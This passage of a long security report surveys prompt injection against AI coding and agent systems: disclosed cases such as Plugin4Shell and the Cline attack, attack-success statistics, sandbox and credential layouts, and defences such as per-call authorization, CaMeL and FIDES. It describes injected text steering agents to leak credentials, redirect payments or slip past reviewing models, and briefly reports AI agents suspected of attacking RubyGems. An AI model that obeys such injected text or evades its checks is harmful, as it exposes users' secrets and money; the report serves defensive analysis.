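Several of the autumn's prominent cases were again demonstrations, including the flaws in coding tools' built-in browsers covered in *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, which AIR Security disclosed in September. Marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version, but Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check that the code they received matched that version.

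Another case involved a real attack but a different mechanism. In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public store of software packages, suspended new registrations because of what looked like malicious activity. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that by September researchers had come to believe OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### Why the public record may mislead

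Some flaws are missing from official records. CISA's catalogue lists vulnerabilities by CVE, so an attack on a flaw without one won't appear there. OpenAI declined to assign a CVE to the Docker problem in Codex, and the researchers who attacked phone agents struggled to find anyone responsible for receiving their reports. Cline had a reporting channel but left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks.

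Flaws that developers fix before a stable release also bias the record. AutoJack's vulnerable code reached only people who used development versions, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of what would have happened if Microsoft had shipped it to everyone.

Many of the companies that report attacks, including Sysdig, Wiz, Zscaler, Datadog and StepSecurity, also sell protection against them. This gives them a reason to publicize threats and to call a probe an exploitation. They also have data that few others can collect. Their timestamps and logs deserve more weight than their conclusions about the size of the threat. Datadog's account is more credible because the company admits that the bot ran code in one of its own jobs.

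Victims may not recognize an attack, because an agent normally acts through its user's account and a harmful command can look like one the user requested. Clark warns that in PraisonAI's logs, successful requests without a login look identical to legitimate ones. The Cline attacker installed a conspicuous program through thousands of downloads, but an attack that quietly copied a few keys from one laptop might never have been reported publicly.

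### What a laboratory success rate says about risk

A success rate measures how often an attack works once it reaches a particular agent under test conditions. Risk also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can do if it obeys:

Expected harmful attacks = attempts that reach the agent × P(agent obeys) × P(obeying causes harm)

Laboratory studies of prompt injection mostly measure the middle term. Developers can learn of a risk from these studies before attackers show any interest in it, but they can't use the results to predict the number of victims. Zscaler's result of four models in 26 counts a rarely used model as heavily as a popular one, so it doesn't even measure the average risk to users.

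The number of attempts matters too. Hamsen and colleagues cite a test in which an attacker had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 in 100 attempts. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% in only ten. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then for Opus

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.217, so p ≈ 0.0024.

That is about one success in 400 attempts for Opus, compared with about one in 12 for Haiku. The gap is far larger than it appears from the two published percentages. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts against Opus would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and a model may resist every variant of a weak attack. But a low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance when anyone can submit bug reports for free.

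A few refusals in the field are also weak evidence. Datadog's agent resisted both injections, but with only two attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is 0 to 84%.

Datadog had a better reason to be confident that a successful attack would do limited damage. Hamsen and colleagues say that even if its sorting agent had obeyed and run the attacker's code, the attacker couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository. Cline's agent did the same kind of work, but its job shared a cache with one that held the release credentials, so the same attack success rate would have meant a much greater risk for Cline.

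## Where do current agent systems place the trust boundary?

Like Cline's and Datadog's sorting agents, agent products differ in what a successful attack could reach. They use roughly four layouts:

- Everything runs on the user's machine.
- The orchestrator runs on the user's machine, and its commands run in a sandbox.
- The orchestrator runs in the sandbox too, with credentials held outside.
- A remote service runs the orchestrator and sends work to disposable machines.

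The layout determines which programs handle hostile output and what those programs could damage. If the orchestrator itself runs in a sandbox, "host" in this section means the machine outside that sandbox.

### Everything on the user's machine

In the phone agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked, ADB receives each screenshot, and the orchestrator decodes it and later parses the model's reply. In most of these agents, the PC's shell then parses text from that reply. All three programs run on the PC with the user's permissions.

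Claude Code also starts this way, with its shell sandbox off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic, as of 24 November 2026, sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in "auto mode", in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. The review affects whether a command runs, but not what it can reach once running. Web pages usually pass through another model call, and Claude receives that call's answer instead of the raw page.

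### The orchestrator on the host, commands in a sandbox

Codex, Cursor and Zed (a code editor with a built-in agent) use operating system features to confine shell commands. The rest of each program runs normally on the host.

When a test running in Cursor's sandbox prints an error message, Cursor passes the output to the model. If the model replies with another command, Cursor parses the reply, compares the command with a list of approved ones and checks whether it can run in the sandbox. If it can't, a reviewing model on Cursor's servers judges it. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, this reviewer can open files on the user's machine, such as a script that the command would run. If the agent wrote that script after reading hostile text, some of the text may reach the reviewer too.

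These sandboxes often cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host even when the shell sandbox is on. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists only two covered tools, the terminal and the web page fetcher. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the most common mistake is assuming the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

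Cursor's default settings let sandboxed commands read files outside the project, including the folder that holds SSH keys, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. The sandbox's network limits then have to keep those keys from leaving the machine. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a mode that restricts file reads more strictly, but users have to turn it on.

### The whole agent in a sandbox

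Docker Sandboxes runs the orchestrator and its commands in the same small virtual machine. The orchestrator reads the error message from the test inside that machine and includes it in a web request to the model. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a proxy on the host intercepts the request, checks its destination, adds the API key and forwards it. The host therefore handles the request but doesn't act on the error message. The model's reply goes back to the virtual machine, where the orchestrator parses it.

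The agent still has other ways to reach the host. The user's terminal displays the agent's text, and programs in the sandbox can write to the host's clipboard but can't read its existing text. The agent can also call MCP servers through a gateway on the host, and it may share a folder with the user.

The *Overview* for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, recommends a similar arrangement, with the agent's server inside a Docker container. According to OpenHands' installation guide, the official image for its Agent Canvas interface stores settings and secrets in a volume attached to the container. The credentials are therefore closer to the agent's code than in Docker's own product.

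The cloud version of Codex also runs in containers, but handles secrets differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says secrets are available only while a setup phase installs software, and that the service removes them before the agent starts.

### A remote service with disposable workers

Anthropic's Managed Agents service originally ran everything in one container. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved the orchestrator out of that container. The orchestrator now calls a container like any other tool, by sending a name and an input, and gets a string back.

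The error message from the test would return as such a string. The orchestrator records it in a session log stored elsewhere, may reorganize it, and sends it to the model. The orchestrator then parses the model's reply and passes on any tool call. If the call needs an outside service, a separate proxy fetches the credential from a vault, so the orchestrator never has it.

Returning only text closes one of the routes that a shared folder opens, because no settings file arrives for an editor to run. The text still goes to the model, though, and can steer it.

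If a container fails, the orchestrator reports an error to the model and can start a new container. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes a version in which the customer supplies the sandboxes. Each session gets its own sandbox, which shuts down when the session ends. Cursor describes a similar division of work, in which its servers run the orchestrator and a program called a worker on the customer's machine carries out the tool calls and returns the results.

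### Nine systems compared

Each date below is that of the product's documentation, except for the phone agents, where it is the year of the study. Defaults change quickly. For example, Cursor added its reviewing model to the recommended default only on 29 May 2026.

| System and date | Where the loop runs | Where generated code runs | Where the credentials are | What returns to the host | Host programs that read files the agent wrote |
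|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agents studied by Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | PC | Usually none; taps and typing go to the phone | PC | Screenshots, sometimes a list of screen elements | The orchestrator, which opens saved screenshots |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, 19–24 November 2026 | User's machine | User's machine, or a sandbox if turned on | The Mac's keychain, or a protected file on Linux and Windows | Command output, file contents, answers about web pages | Claude Code itself, which loads settings and hooks; programs that open the project |
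| OpenAI's Codex, local version, 7 June 2026 | User's machine | Sandbox with the network off | User's machine | Command output and edited files | Programs that open the project; Git's and Codex's own folders are read-only |
| Cursor, local agent, 24–28 November 2026 | User's machine, with a reviewing model on Cursor's servers | Sandbox where possible | User's machine | Command output and edited files | The editor; the reviewing model can also open files |
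| Zed, 11 August 2026 | User's machine | Sandbox for terminal commands | User's machine | Command output, web pages and edited files | Language servers, the built-in Git client, build tools |
| OpenHands with Docker, 30 May 2026 | Container | Same container | Storage attached to the container | Results shown in the interface; files in shared folders | Programs that open a shared project |
| Docker Sandboxes, 5 December 2026 | Virtual machine | Same virtual machine | Host, where a proxy adds them to requests | Network requests, MCP calls, clipboard text, shared files | Git, editors and build tools, if the folder is shared |
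| Anthropic's Managed Agents, undated | Anthropic's servers | Separate container | Mostly a vault outside the container | A string of text for each call | None by default |
| Cursor Self-Hosted Machines, undated | Cursor's servers | A machine the customer runs | Local credentials stay on the customer's machine | Results of tool calls | Programs on the customer's machine |

### Where should the orchestrator run?

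*Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026), by the software vendor Rivet, describes a debate on this question that began early in 2026. Rivet says the industry is moving orchestrators out of sandboxes for mature projects, and names recent platforms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* seems to recommend the opposite, advising developers to sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts.

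Much of this disagreement arises because the sources describe different machines. In a managed service, code outside the sandbox runs on a server that exists to run orchestrators and doesn't hold the user's personal files, while on a laptop it runs in the user's own account. NVIDIA warns that hooks, scripts and the commands that start MCP servers often run in that account without protection. It adds that a program that checks commands can't monitor what happens after a command starts another program, whereas the operating system's restrictions also apply to that program.

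One reason to move the orchestrator out of the sandbox is convenience. In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, Chase (2026) says that developers can then update an agent without rebuilding its container, and that a sandbox failure doesn't erase the conversation. The main drawback is a network delay on every call. Chase also says that an orchestrator inside a sandbox needs its API keys there, though Docker's proxy is now one way to avoid this.

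Chase also cites a security argument from Nuno Campos of Witan Labs that if the whole agent runs in one sandbox, none of its tools can have more access than the code the model writes. Giving the agent a web search tool therefore gives that code internet access too. If the orchestrator runs outside the sandbox, the search tool can use the internet while the code has no connection. Docker's MCP gateway also allows this separation, but Docker's *Architecture* shows that local MCP servers then run on the host, outside the virtual machine.

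Anthropic moved its orchestrator out of the shared container to improve both security and speed. When everything shared a container, a prompt injection could expose credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrowing the credentials' permissions would have helped, but Anthropic thought this relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them. Containers also had to start before the model could begin work. After the change, the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. These figures are good evidence that the change improved speed, but they don't measure security.

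OpenHands, by contrast, stopped requiring a container for its tools. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) explains that the first version ran the agent and its tools as separate processes, with the tools always in Docker. Either process could crash while the other continued, which corrupted the session. The second version runs both in one process by default. This also suits MCP, which assumes that agents can use local files and credentials directly.

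Anthropic separated the two parts and OpenHands combined them, both partly to stop crashes from ruining sessions. Both new designs keep a lasting record of events from which a session can resume, which probably matters more for reliability than where the orchestrator runs. In a 15-day comparison, OpenHands' new version had 61% fewer failures caused by the system itself, but the redesign changed many other things, so this doesn't show that combining the processes helped.

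Optional sandboxing protects only the people who turn it on, though Wang and colleagues say it preserves flexibility "without sacrificing safety". OpenHands recommends Docker in its documentation, but its *Agent Canvas* presents a server running on the user's laptop without Docker as the default starting point.

Each position protects something different. An orchestrator inside a sandbox can misread the model's reply without directly endangering the host. If the hotel-search agent had run in a virtual machine, the attacker's code would have started there, with access only to what the virtual machine could reach.

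When the orchestrator runs in the same container or virtual machine as the agent's code, that code can interfere with it. Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside its virtual machine and relies on the machine's outer boundary, so hostile code could change the orchestrator or any logs stored beside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Keeping the inner sandbox on reduces this risk, and Anthropic says users can run Claude Code's shell sandbox inside a container or virtual machine.

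A remote service can protect both the user's machine and the orchestrator. But if many customers share the service, a flaw in how it parses output could affect more than one of them, while a flaw in a laptop's orchestrator usually endangers one person's files. Mendral, which builds agents for whole engineering teams, says shared agents raise problems that developers of single-user agents don't encounter.

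### Using a credential without holding it

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox stops the agent's code from copying it, but the code may still be able to use it. Docker Sandboxes keeps private SSH keys on the host, yet by default any process in the sandbox can use them through the host's key program to log in to a server or sign data. That program can't distinguish requests that serve the user's task from those prompted by untrusted text. An attacker could therefore misuse a key without obtaining it, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

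Anthropic limits misuse of GitHub access in Claude Code's cloud sessions. The virtual machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session, and a proxy outside the machine adds the real GitHub credential. The proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. GitHub's rules determine which branches the agent can change, so if the user can bypass a rule, the agent may be able to bypass it too.

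The description of Managed Agents is less clear. Anthropic says that credentials are never reachable from the sandbox, but also that it connects each repository's access token to the sandbox's Git settings during setup. It says the agent never handles the token, but doesn't explain what stops other code in the sandbox from reading it.

Codex's cloud service removes its setup secrets after setup so that they can't be stolen or misused later. The drawback is that the agent can't use them either, for example to download a private software library that wasn't installed during setup. For its hosted agents, OpenAI warns that generated code can read environment variables, and tells developers to put secrets in a vault instead.

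### How convenience features change each layout

Even a virtual machine protects the host less when the two share a folder, as Docker's standard run command arranges, because programs on the host, such as editors and build tools, may run what the agent wrote. Zed's documentation gives two less obvious examples. A language server, which analyses code as the user works, can automatically run code from the project, and some command prompts run Git every time they appear.

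Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy to edit, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files that Git ignores. Docker also offers a sandbox with no shared project folder, which avoids this, but the user then has to move files in and out some other way.

Shared instructions can also connect agents that are otherwise separate. Docker lets several sandboxes share one store of "skills", which are instructions and scripts for agents. Docker warns that one sandbox may be able to change a skill that an agent in another sandbox later uses, which places both sandboxes in the same trust boundary.

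Tools that need the user's login create a different exception. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a strict configuration for projects that handle unpublished security flaws. It blocks shell commands from reading most of the user's home folder, but runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox because the tool needs credentials from the operating system's keychain. To compensate, it requires approval for commands that change anything and forbids those that would reveal the token.

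The Chrome connector described earlier can let an agent use sites where the user is already signed in. In the two layouts with the orchestrator on the user's machine, this adds the user's online accounts to what the agent can already reach. An agent in Docker's virtual machine could get the same access if the user registered the connector as a local MCP server, because the connector would run on the host. The agent could then act in the user's email account even if it couldn't read any files in the user's home folder.

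The risk of a remote service depends on which machine it uses as the worker. A disposable worker has no signed-in browser unless someone provides one. But Cursor lets customers use a laptop as the worker, and a connector there could reach the owner's accounts. The agent's code would also run on the same machine as the owner's files and local credentials, even though the orchestrator runs on Cursor's servers.

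Some systems also let commands run outside the sandbox so that work can continue. When a sandbox restriction makes a command fail in Cursor, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox with the reviewing model's approval. On Linux, Zed may run a command without a sandbox if the program that creates the sandbox isn't available, and it shows a warning in the output.

Agents with similar interfaces can also run in different places. Users type into a browser for both Claude Code's cloud sessions and its Remote Control feature. Cloud sessions run in a virtual machine, but Remote Control connects the web page to Claude Code on the user's own computer and adds no sandbox.

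## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The layouts in the previous section limit what an attacker can reach after a successful attack. Other defences are meant to stop untrusted content from causing the action at all, but each covers only part of the path. Relays and direct contact can often be fixed fairly easily in ordinary software, for example by passing arguments separately or requiring a login. Steering is harder to fix, and the defences with the strongest guarantees against it also make agents fail at many harmless tasks.

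### Training and filters

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack other models so that OpenAI can fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI also says its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, which means the scores no longer show differences between good models.

Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails and web pages, still succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The remaining 2.87% may not be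 comparable with the August figure, because the tests may differ.

Anthropic's figures are even lower in some settings. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the later Opus 5.5 did at least as well on every injection test the company reports.

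These rates apply only to the attacks that testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If those 720 trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval would put the true success rate for those scenarios below about 0.5%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that wasn't among the firm's scenarios and didn't tell the model to do anything harmful. It succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

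The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With extra safeguards, that figure was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, 20 attempts would have given a 98% chance of at least one success. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, but the average doesn't show which ones.

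*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are no longer the newest, but some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and several model families, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it on other targets.

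Filters can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent using GPT-4o completed 61% of its tasks while under attack, but 32% with a filter that detected injections. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70%.

Training that lowers attack rates is useful, especially for an agent that can do little damage, but it doesn't create a security boundary. A model's resistance varies with the wording and the setting, whereas a correct parser handles an ampersand the same way every time, whoever wrote it. Training also does little about relays, which don't require the model to follow any instructions.

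### Checking each call

Per-call authorization is a check, made outside the model, on whether to carry out each action the model proposes. It is designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes propose a harmful action. Many agents lack this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call with particular values is allowed.

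LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, normally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. A developer can attach code that observes the call, but that code's return value can't block it. LlamaIndex likewise checks that the tool exists and then passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit adds a fixed list of permitted actions and can use an API key with limited permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever customer and amount the model specified. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote service, which may have further checks.

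The paper's worked example is an agent that manages payments for a merchant. One of its tools changes the account that receives the merchant's money. An attacker's text leads the model to propose switching to the attacker's account. The account identifier has the right format, and the agent is allowed to use the tool, so LangChain makes the change. The test used a fixed reply in place of the model's to make the result repeatable, and it simulated the merchant's system.

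The paper's own control, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate first rejects any tool its policy doesn't mention. It then compares restricted arguments with their approved values, checks that any payment is a real number under a ceiling, and requires an identifier that prevents the same payment from going through twice. If any error occurs, it refuses the call. The model can't edit the policy or supply values for it. If it could, text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the policy.

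A companion test of 27 models measured how often they would attempt an unauthorized call. The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for 15 flagships. Results varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini attempted the call every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The source gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and these were attempts in a sandbox rather than successful thefts. Still, the results suggest that a company that switches to a cheaper model should expect to rely more on its outside checks.

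ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. It wrongly refused none of ten harmless calls, but with so few calls, the 95% confidence interval for the false refusal rate extends to 31%. The prepared attempts had earlier exposed a mistake in a prototype, which accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number.

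One person wrote the paper, built ScopeGate and designed its tests, so independent attackers might find more weaknesses. Outside work by Dantuluri and Sundi supports the audit. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in control over delegated authority in any of the three. The MCP specification offered partial protection.

Such a check takes almost no time. Dantuluri and Sundi's control takes about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, compared with about 0.19 seconds for a full check by their company's filtering model. Writing the policy and keeping it current takes more work. If a merchant really does change banks, somebody has to update the approved list by a route the model can't influence. That is manageable for payments, but nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent might need. A broad rule can miss a dangerous detail, as Codex's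 list of "safe" commands did.

Per-call authorization mainly limits steering, but it can also stop a relay if the policy is narrow enough. The hotel agent, for example, would have been safe if its search had accepted only names from a list of cities. Per-call authorization can't block a web page's script from connecting to a local service, because that connection isn't one of the model's tool calls.

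It also doesn't account for why the model chose a permitted value. If the merchant has two approved accounts, a stranger's email could still cause the agent to switch between them. Surapani and colleagues argue that each decision should therefore combine a record of who delegated the authority with a record of where the content behind the request came from.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control keeps that second record by applying the provenance tracking described earlier to agents. It does not make the model harder to mislead.

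Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send private mail to an attacker. The protection works in three steps:

1. The orchestrator labels each piece of data by its source. It marks the stranger's email as untrusted and can also record who may read each message.
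2. Anything made from that data inherits the strictest labels. A summary is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.
3. Before a sensitive action, code outside the model compares the labels with a policy. It refuses if untrusted data could have influenced the decision, or if the recipient isn't allowed to read the contents.

For a summary of two messages a and b, the second step gives

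readers(summary) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

If Alice and Bob may read the first message, and Bob and Carol the second, the agent may send the summary only to Bob.

The drawback is that one email from a stranger makes everything the model does afterwards untrusted. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft added only the labels and checks to an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. Across four simulated settings, the average share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 84% to 42%.

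FIDES recovers some of that loss by hiding untrusted data from the main model and giving it a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the main model needs information from the hidden text, a second model with no access to tools reads the text and returns an answer. That answer can be restricted to yes or no, for example when the question is whether three emails contain a meeting request. The answer could still be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, and did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

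CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, makes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model processes untrusted text when the program requires it. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and can check a policy before each tool call. Untrusted text can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

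Prompt Flow Integrity, from Kim and colleagues, also hides untrusted data behind placeholders and has a separate agent with few permissions read it. The main difference is that it asks the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive action or the main agent is about to follow instructions in that data.

### What the three systems gain and lose

Researchers tested all three on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, but with different models and modifications, so the results below can't be used to rank them. The CaMeL results come from later work by other teams. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the overhead of CaMeL and FIDES in agents that operate a computer through its screen.

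| | CaMeL | FIDES | Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0 of 629 | None that broke the policy | None, if the user refuses every attack |
| Harmless tasks completed | 30% | 50%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent | 62%, compared with 81% for an unprotected agent |
| Added cost | Token overhead of 1.88 times on screen-based tasks | Token overhead of 29.6 times on screen-based tasks | 63% more time and 91% more tokens |

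The zeros reported for FIDES exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful with the checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted all three after examining them by hand. One reason they gave for discounting cases was that the policy allowed the action. They had also labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which types of data attackers will use, and data from a source wrongly labelled as trusted would pass every later check.

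Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever their system warned the user, since the user might then refuse. On tasks that used a shell, time more than tripled and cost nearly quadrupled, partly because the main agent kept trying new commands after the restricted agent failed.

FIDES used far more tokens than CaMeL on screen-based tasks because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step, whereas CaMeL planned once.

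A secure agent ought to refuse some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the labels forbid. Other tasks fail because the model makes mistakes. In 76% of the failures that Kim and colleagues analysed, the model had misused a placeholder or badly worded its query about the hidden data. These mistakes should become less common as models improve.

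Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems. CaMeL reduced the completion rate on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Developers also had to describe in advance what every tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output.

The security benefit on current benchmarks has shrunk too. In the same study's injection tests, even without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. CaMeL's value is against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, such as Rehberger's against auto mode, because a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist them.

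### Where tracking stops working

CaMeL's separation of plan and data can be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the information to an outsider. The instruction didn't change the lead agent's plan, but the lead agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

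All three agents were using CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this problem if at least one tool returns untrusted data. They fix it by giving each request separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the new channels. The new channels reduced task completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

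CaMeL also depends on its policy checks more than its record of zero successful attacks suggests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a rerun of CaMeL with those checks off. In one category of attack with one model, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. In another case, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that could turn whatever the file said into tool calls. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system finished 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29. Both papers' results deserve caution because each promotes a competitor to CaMeL.

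*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a limit that better engineering may not remove. If the user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a document, the document has to determine who gets the money. Four independently designed systems left the same few cases unsolved, including this one. The label can show that the payee came from an untrusted file, but the user asked the agent to take the payee from that file. Checking whether the payee is right requires another source of information, such as a list of known suppliers.

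An attacker can also make the screen look as if a different branch of the plan applies, even when the plan is fixed in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that manipulated screens could mislead its protected agents, including when two models checked the page in different ways.

### Signing a delegated task

In a group of agents, one agent often needs to prove to another that a request has approval. A signed token can do this. It names the task and permitted resources, and its cryptographic signature shows that somebody with the right key issued it. The receiving agent can also refuse the same token if it is presented twice.

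Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much the signature contributes. In their system, one agent gathers information, another approves or rejects the task, and a third can change a database of emails. They replaced the approving agent with a compromised program that had the signing key. Without protection, every unsafe action went ahead, and requiring a valid token made no difference because the attacker could sign one. A separate policy check, used alone, blocked all the unsafe actions.

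The signature showed who had approved the action, but not whether the action was allowed. Google's repository had the same flaw, because it accepted a comment based on the account that posted it. The test used only one model and 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and compared the token and the policy in a single run. In that run, the policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results. They also wrote a policy that ignored those labels and checked only the action and the resources involved. It also stopped every unsafe action, but they tested it only alongside the token check, and they had written both the policy and the tasks.

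Signatures still help against an attacker who doesn't have the key, a case Safin and colleagues didn't test. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test, which had no live model, their control rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. A stolen token did work if the thief could also present the victim's identity, so an organization has to protect both.

Safin and colleagues' other attack shows that an imperfect filter can make an agent more useful when a reliable check follows it. They put a fake approval in a document that the first agent read. The approving agent never accepted the fake approval, but its presence caused the agent to reject 49% of legitimate tasks as well. A filter that removed the fake approval reduced this to 7%. The filter also caused the approving agent to accept about 4% of unsafe tasks, which the policy then stopped.

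### Asking a person

When software can't tell whether an action is wanted, it can ask the user for approval, but each request takes the user's attention. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a simulated user, an agent that asked before every tool call would have interrupted the user 4.11 times per task, while Prompt Flow Integrity asked 1.49 times. At 20 tasks a day, that is about 30 questions instead of 82. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, asked only about once in 25 tasks, but attacks succeeded in 72% of tasks.

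Kim and colleagues measured how many questions people would face, but not how well they would answer them. They acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to judge a warning or may approve it for convenience. Their system shows users the data, its source and what the agent is about to do with it, to help them decide. Users can also choose to trust a source permanently, which saves time but could let in content from a stranger who later gains write access to that source.

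The question may also never appear if a manipulated screen misleads the model that decides when to ask, as Zhang and colleagues warned about Android agents. Prompt Flow Integrity avoids this by using fixed rules, rather than the model's judgement, to trigger warnings. But on a phone, those rules would produce an exhausting number of warnings, because a screenshot mixes text from many sources and nearly every tap after the first screenshot depends on untrusted data. Zhang and colleagues propose asking based on an action's effect instead. This would interrupt the user less often, but a developer has to decide in advance which effects matter.

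Approval is weakest against a relay. A person who sees that the agent is about to type "Tom & Jerry" has no reason to refuse, but once they approve, the shell treats the ampersand as an operator instead of text.

### Matching defences to routes

The table includes safe parsing and protection for local services, two kinds of fix from earlier sections, because none of the defences above can replace them.

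| Defence | Steering | Relay | Direct contact | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Makes it rarer | Unreliable | No effect once the page has loaded | Some harmless work blocked |
| Per-call authorization | Limits the damage | Stops it if only known safe values are allowed | No effect if the content bypasses the agent's tools | Writing and updating a policy |
| Information-flow control | Blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data | Can keep untrusted text away from a tool but doesn't repair the tool | No effect if the content bypasses the agent's tools | Lost tasks and extra model use |
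| Signed delegation with a policy | Limits what a misled agent can get others to do | No effect on parsing | Keeps out callers without a token | Managing keys and identities |
| Human approval | Helps if the person is asked and notices | Weak, because the text can look harmless | No effect if nobody is asked | Attention |
| Argument lists and fixed grammars | No effect | Stops the parsing errors they cover | No effect | Code changes and less flexibility |
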